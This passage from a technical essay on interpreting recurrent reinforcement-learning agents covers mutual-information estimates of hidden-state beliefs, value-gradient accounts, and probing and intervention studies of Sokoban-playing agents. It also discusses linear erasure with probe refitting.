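A rise in information during training could also come from changed behaviour. An agent that learns to walk down the whole corridor visits more states, so there is more for its hidden state to record. The team tested GRU agents on histories generated by policies with different amounts of random action, including a fully random policy. The information still rose under the fully random policy, which generates the same distribution of histories at every stage of training. This is good evidence that the recurrent network itself had changed.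 The information was lower when the actions were noisier, but part of that drop may be due to the different states visited.

### Variables that don't matter for control

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. For the GRU, the hidden state's information about the relevant belief increased during training, while its information about the irrelevant variables decreased. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy.

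This contrast is stronger evidence than the rise alone, because a general improvement in memory would have raised both. One of the long-memory cells was an exception. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, it did not reach a high return, gain information about the relevant belief or discard the irrelevant variables.

The absolute values are harder to compare. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the GRU's hidden state had more information about them than about the relevant ones even after training, because the irrelevant variables had more entropy. An experimenter who looked only at the final values might conclude that the agent relied most on the irrelevant variables.

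### The estimator is a probe too

Lambrechts and colleagues could not calculate the mutual information directly, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. The method, MINE, gives the network T pairs of a hidden state and a belief. Some pairs come from the same moment, and others combine the hidden state from one moment with the belief from another. The network learns scores that make the following lower bound as large as possible:

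I(h; b) ≥ E_matched[T(h, b)] − ln E_shuffled[e^{T(h, b)}]

The bound is exact only for the best possible T. The network used for T had two hidden layers of 256 units and was trained on 10,000 samples, so its capacity as a probe was limited. If it missed a relationship between hidden state and belief, the estimate would be too low. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the hidden state contains more information about the belief, or that the same information has become easier for this network to find. Likewise, the falling estimate for irrelevant variables doesn't prove that the agent erased information about them.

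The estimates could also be too high. Lambrechts and colleagues' formula for the final estimate uses the samples on which they trained the network, so overfitting could raise it. In the deterministic T-Maze, the estimates can be checked against the known entropy, and they stayed below it. The Mountain Hike has no such check, because after one move the hidden state and the exact belief both depend on a real-valued observation, and in exact arithmetic their mutual information can be infinite. The team approximated each belief by a set of sampled states, so the finite estimates depend on that approximation as well as on the network.

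McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that sample size limits how large a reliable lower bound on mutual information can be. If a method computes a lower bound from N independent samples, and that bound holds with 99 per cent probability for any distribution, then with at least 96 per cent probability the bound will not exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

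The bound that MINE uses has a limit of about ln N because it averages the exponential of T's scores over shuffled pairs. Let F be the highest score that T can give. In the best case, all matched pairs in the sample score F and all shuffled pairs score 0, so the estimate is F. But a type of shuffled pair with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from a sample of N. If such pairs also score F, the true average of the exponential is at least e^F/N, and the true bound is at most about F − (F − ln N) = ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

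With 10,000 samples, ln N is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. The T-Maze estimates of up to 7 bits are below this limit, although that alone doesn't make them accurate. To guarantee 30 bits, the experimenter would need about a billion independent samples, and therefore even more time steps.

These limits hardly matter for a label such as parity, which has an entropy of only 1 bit. The experimenter knows the label's entropy from the simulator and can estimate its conditional entropy given the hidden state from an ordinary probe's held-out loss. McAllester and Stratos recommend a similar method for large mutual information, estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, but the difference is no longer guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

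### Beliefs and value gradients

An agent may not need the whole belief to act well. In May 2026, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven argued in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that, in continuous control, the hidden state need only contain the gradient of the value function. The value function gives the lowest total cost achievable from each state. Its gradient describes how that cost would change if the state were slightly different, such as if a robot's arm were a little higher or moving a little faster. Under the paper's assumptions about costs and dynamics, the optimal action depends on the future only through this gradient, which control theorists call the co-state.

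The argument is exact under partial observability when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. The belief is then a normal distribution with mean x̂, and the hidden state can be

h = P x̂

where P is a matrix that the costs and dynamics determine. In this case a linear probe cannot tell whether the state stores the estimate x̂ or the value gradient, because P is invertible and each is a linear transformation of the other. The paper treats the two accounts as nested: the belief contains everything that could be useful, and the value gradient is the part that the action requires.

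Leeftink and colleagues looked for a difference in a nonlinear task, in which an agent must bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its variables. They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and their value gradients, trained recurrent agents with 64 units, and fitted ridge regressions from the hidden states to the gradients. For comparison, they fitted another regression from the true state to the gradient. This regression explained 87 per cent of the variance on the optimal trajectories, which they treated as the ceiling for a memory that only tracks the state. They recalculated this ceiling for the states that each agent visited.

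| Recurrent cell | R² with reward only | Relative to ceiling | R² with gradient loss | Relative to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| S6, a state-space model | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

Of the six cell types tested, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling when the agents learned from reward alone. The paper's proposal therefore mainly describes what a hidden state could usefully contain, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces it. An additional loss trained the hidden state to predict the value gradient estimated by the critic, the network that predicts future reward. With this loss, five of the six cell types clearly exceeded the ceiling, but the loss trains the agent on nearly the same quantity that the probe then decodes.

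Exceeding the ceiling is also ambiguous, because the ceiling applies to a linear function of the true state, while a hidden state may contain nonlinear functions of it, such as squares and products. A linear probe could combine these to approximate the value gradient even if the agent had never computed it. A stricter comparison would condition on these nonlinear functions, or fit the same regression to an untrained recurrent network given the same observations.

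The value-gradient account also changes how to interpret a failed probe. If two environment states require the same action and have the same future costs, an agent loses nothing by merging them, but a probe for the full belief will then miss the distinction. For the T-Maze, the corresponding probe target is the treasure's side, a single bit that can be tested separately from the agent's position.

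## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe reads

The methods so far compare what probes can predict from recorded hidden states. They don't intervene on the agent, so they can't show whether its actions depend on the variable being probed. A variable is readable if a probe of a specified kind can predict it from h_t. The agent has computed the variable if the network, rather than the probe, derived it from the history. The agent uses the variable if changing the value encoded in h_t would change how the agent acts.

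High selectivity is evidence that the variable can be read from the hidden state and, if the probe is simple, some evidence that the agent computed it. It doesn't indicate whether the agent uses the variable, because neither the real task nor the control task involves the agent's behaviour.

### Encoded but unused variables

The parity agent sees at each step whether it controls the current bit. Once the bit has appeared, its source no longer matters, since only the bit's value affects the parity. But the GRU mixes every input into its state, so a linear probe could probably still decode a step later whether the coin supplied the previous bit. The probe could be accurate and selective even if no action ever depended on this variable.

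In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could decode linguistic properties the task did not require. In synthetic tasks, probes decoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were random noise.

### Reversing the parity

To test for use, the experimenter changes the hidden state during an episode and observes what the agent does. A linear probe supplies the direction of the change. Let its score be s = w·h_t + b, where a positive score means even and a negative one odd. The smallest change that reverses the score is

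h′_t = h_t − (2s/‖w‖²) · w

because the new score is s − 2s = −s. The experimenter makes this change once, say after bit 8 of 16, and then lets the network run normally.

Suppose the agent normally wins 95 per cent of the episodes in which it controls the last bit. If it carries a running parity along w and acts on it, then after the change it should choose the wrong bit almost every time and win about 5 per cent. If the change merely damages the state, the agent's choice should become unrelated to the parity, and it should win about half. A fall to 50 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence of use than a fall to 5. Changing the state at step 8 also helps to distinguish a running parity from a decision about the last bit, because the agent cannot have made that decision yet.

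The control is a shift of equal length in a random direction. In 128 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.07 with w, so the shift changes the probe's score by about 7 per cent as much as a shift along w does. If the agent still wins 95 per cent of the episodes after random shifts, it is not sensitive to every disturbance of that size.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

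In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues applied this kind of test to an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

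The agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to know where things are. Bush and colleagues instead probed for what it was going to do. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict "never". The experimenter knows the correct labels only after the episode ends.

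The smallest probes are linear and read only the 32 numbers at the square in question, so with five possible answers each has 160 weights. Such a probe has no direct access to boxes, walls or targets elsewhere on the board, so it cannot compute a route by itself. Any information it uses about the rest of the board must already have reached that square through the network. Wider probes read a 3 × 3 patch and have 1,440 weights.

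Most squares are labelled "never", so accuracy would be a poor measure. Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five answers and averages the five results. The table gives averages of their published per-answer scores on levels not used to train the probes.

| Target | Probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
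| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A one-square probe on the observation has only one input, which of seven things the square contains, so it can produce at most seven different outputs. Its score doubles with the 3 × 3 patch, which shows how much a wider probe can infer from the board itself. The probes on the cell state improve much less with the wider patch. An untrained DRC would be a stricter baseline than the observation, because its convolutions also carry information from neighbouring squares.

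Forcing the agent to stand still for its first five steps gives better evidence that the network computes the plan. The probe's predictions improve over the 15 internal updates, even though the board and the probe's weights stay fixed. This might only mean that the probe fits the earliest states poorly, but the extra time also improves the agent's play. On 200 levels designed to penalize a hasty first push, the agent solved none without the delay and most with it.

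Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. They trained linear probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the move a given number of steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation. The agent therefore seems to organise its plan by square rather than by time step.

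### Steering the agent onto a longer route

For the interventions, the team built levels with a short and a long solution. Without interference, the agent takes the short one. Let g be the 32 numbers at a square and w_k the probe's weights for answer k. The intervention is

g′ = g + w_k

The team added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had moved as intended. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from five randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

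| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were surprisingly effective, probably because each level has only two sensible routes, so anything that puts the agent off the short route leaves only the long one. Their success rates for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some random vectors must have diverted the agent often and others hardly at all. Five random probes are too few to measure such a variable baseline well. Even so, the trained vectors did far better than the random ones for the agent's path, and for the box's path in layer 3. The result for the box's path in layer 1 is less convincing.

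Bush and colleagues also show that the decoded plan changes after an intervention. The change at the edited square occurs by construction, since adding w_k raises the probe's score for answer k by ‖w_k‖². Changes at other squares are more informative, because the network has to produce them.

The team then tried to help the agent in the 200 levels that it fails without a delay, and some interventions made it solve them. A solved level is harder to attribute to general disturbance than a detour is, because the agent still has to complete the puzzle. In the second layer, vectors for the agent's direction worked well, but vectors for the box's direction did no better than random ones, even though the one-square probe read the box's direction most accurately from that layer. The layer where a variable is easiest to read therefore need not be the one where changing it has the most effect.

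### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on difficult standard levels rather than specially designed ones. They shifted the state only as far as needed to raise a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖² · p

where p contains the probe's weights. If the score already exceeds α, the state stays the same. For the probes that predict directions, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They then measured how often the agent's action changed as intended.

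| Probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | At least one alternative works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's directions, but neither had much effect on what the agent did. Only the probe for the box directions had a clear effect. The agent's movements may be readable largely because they follow from its plan for the boxes.

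Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the intervention often failed when the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so they added the last column, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. But three attempts would raise the score anyway. If each succeeded independently with a probability of 0.493, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.507³ = 87 per cent of the time. The reported 82.5 per cent is lower than this, so it is not evidence for the dead-end explanation.

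Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent directions had a small effect, but their test was harder than the one in which Bush and colleagues obtained success rates above 90 per cent. Bush and colleagues changed several squares, repeated the change at every step and used levels with a second available route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square in ordinary levels, where the plan for the boxes may leave the agent little choice. They suggest that the rest of the state still contains the old plan, which contradicts the change.

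They also used a probe to look for a value for each candidate plan and found none. Partly for this reason, they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not compare several plans before choosing one.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found a mechanism for such a choice in the same network. They inspected the network's 96 channels directly instead of training probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across all the squares. In 59 of the channels, which the team calls path channels, high values mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction, or in one of several directions.

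To test these labels, the team erased each channel's previous value and let the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels. This removes only the information that the network cannot recompute. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

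Changing the channels directly also redirected the agent more often than the probes had. The success rate for box movements was 86.3 per cent, compared with 82.5 for the probe, which is within the margins of error. For agent movements, it was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes being trained only to predict, so that they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This explanation fits the agent probe better than the box probe, which was already almost as effective as the channels. Changing four channels that pass the next action to the policy head succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because those channels carry the action itself.

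The team's analysis of the weights bears on whether the network computed the plan. Some convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares, start a path next to a box or a target. Others extend the path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the team deleted the connections between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The agent was trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, but could solve a 40 × 40 level after the team multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4.

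When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the probes' labels record only the next push. The network also stores the second push in separate long-term channels and transfers it to the short-term channels after the first box has passed.

This account depends on human judgement, because the team labelled the channels by inspection and could not interpret 21 of them. The team also knew from the earlier probes what to look for. But the results of deleting and rescaling particular kernels don't depend on how well a probe was trained, and the team found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained networks.

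### States that the agent never reaches

A shift along w can produce a hidden state that never occurs in normal play. Bush and colleagues found that very strong interventions succeeded less often, and that changing additional squares at that strength lowered the success rate further. They attribute this to activations outside the usual range. An intervention may therefore fail because the shift disrupted the agent, even if the agent uses the variable.

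A successful intervention can also mislead, because shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction can change the action even when the agent never uses the stored variable. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates. The first stores the variable, but the policy ignores it. The second is always zero in normal play, although the policy would react if it changed. Because the second coordinate never varies in the training data, the probe's weight on it doesn't affect accuracy and may keep its random starting value. A shift along the probe's direction then moves both coordinates, and the change in the second alters the action. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which an intervention works through a normally dormant pathway.

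As a precaution, the experimenter can replace only the component along w, using its value from a real episode in which the variable was different. This keeps the component in its normal range, though its combination with the rest of the state may still be unusual. The experimenter should also check that the states vary along w. In one pretrained network in *Refit the Probe*, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so removing that direction could reveal little.

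### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

Another common intervention deletes the probe's direction instead of shifting the state along it. With w scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h·w) w

When researchers alter the hidden states to remove a variable, they often conclude that the network needed the variable if its performance collapses, and that it didn't if nothing changes. Yuhang Jiang's *Refit the Probe* argues that both conclusions assume the variable is gone, and tests this assumption by training a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

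Deleting what a probe reads may not remove the information from the hidden state. For example, if the state holds two copies of the parity, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first, the deletion leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the parity perfectly. The network fails if it also reads the first copy, but its performance doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network could do the task without the parity.

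Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which deletes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a set limit is reached. He compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows his LSTMs and GRUs, all of which reached the limit of 100 deleted directions out of 128. The loss is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

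| Task | Network | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 85.9% | 50% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity | GRU | 64.6% | 50% | 77.9% | 2.4% |
| Permutation product | LSTM | 56.1% | 16.7% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutation product | GRU | 34.9% | 16.7% | 85.3% | 2.8% |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 42.2% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 63.1% |
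| Bracket depth | GRU | 38.1% | 9.1% | 90.4% | 64.1% |

For parity and the permutation product, the contrast with random directions is strong evidence that the networks use the deleted directions. Deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9 per cent on these tasks, which would have suggested that the variable hardly mattered. For bracket depth, deleting 100 random directions does so much damage that 32 directions give a better comparison. At 32, the LSTM lost 57.1 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for random directions, and the GRU lost 72.6 per cent, against 14.0 per cent.

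But Jiang's objection still applies to the recurrent networks. A new probe read the parity from the LSTM's altered states with 85.9 per cent accuracy, so much of the information remained when the network failed. The result shows that the network relies on certain directions, but it doesn't show that the network needs the parity. The erasure was closer to complete in Mamba-2, a state-space model. After an average of 66 deletions, a new probe read the parity with 51.7 per cent accuracy and the network lost 97.2 per cent.

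In one run of the related model Mamba, deleting 23 directions reduced the new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, yet the network still solved the parity task. The directions were deleted from the last layer, so the network's answers depended only on the altered states. Those states presumably still encoded parity nonlinearly. Even complete linear erasure therefore doesn't guarantee that a variable is gone.

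Jiang altered the values passed between layers in networks that are not agents, not the vector that an LSTM carries to the next time step. In an agent, the experimenter would have to erase the variable from the carried vector at every step. If the experimenter erased it only once, a maze agent could recover its position from the next image, and the test would wrongly suggest that the stored position didn't matter.

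### What interventions and control tasks can each settle

A control task cannot show that the agent uses a variable, because probe accuracy and selectivity on the recorded states would stay the same even if the experimenter disconnected the policy head from the hidden state. Intervening on the hidden state can show this, if the agent's behaviour changes in the way the variable predicts and random shifts to the state don't have the same effect.

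An intervention doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. In Sokoban, a probe might partly rely on familiar arrangements of walls and boxes around a square. To test this, the experimenter could assign a random direction to each 3 × 3 arrangement and train the same one-square probe to predict these directions. This control uses ordinary recorded states, so it can't push the network outside its normal range, and it is informative even if the agent never acts on the variable the probe reads.

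A successful intervention also doesn't establish what a direction encodes. Reversing the probe's score at the last step of a parity episode could change the agent's choice even if the direction encodes only the decision to emit a 1, rather than the parity. The experimenter can separate the two with episodes in which the coin, rather than the agent, supplies the last bit. If the agent learns only at that step that it has no control, its state one step earlier should still encode the parity, even though it cannot act on it.
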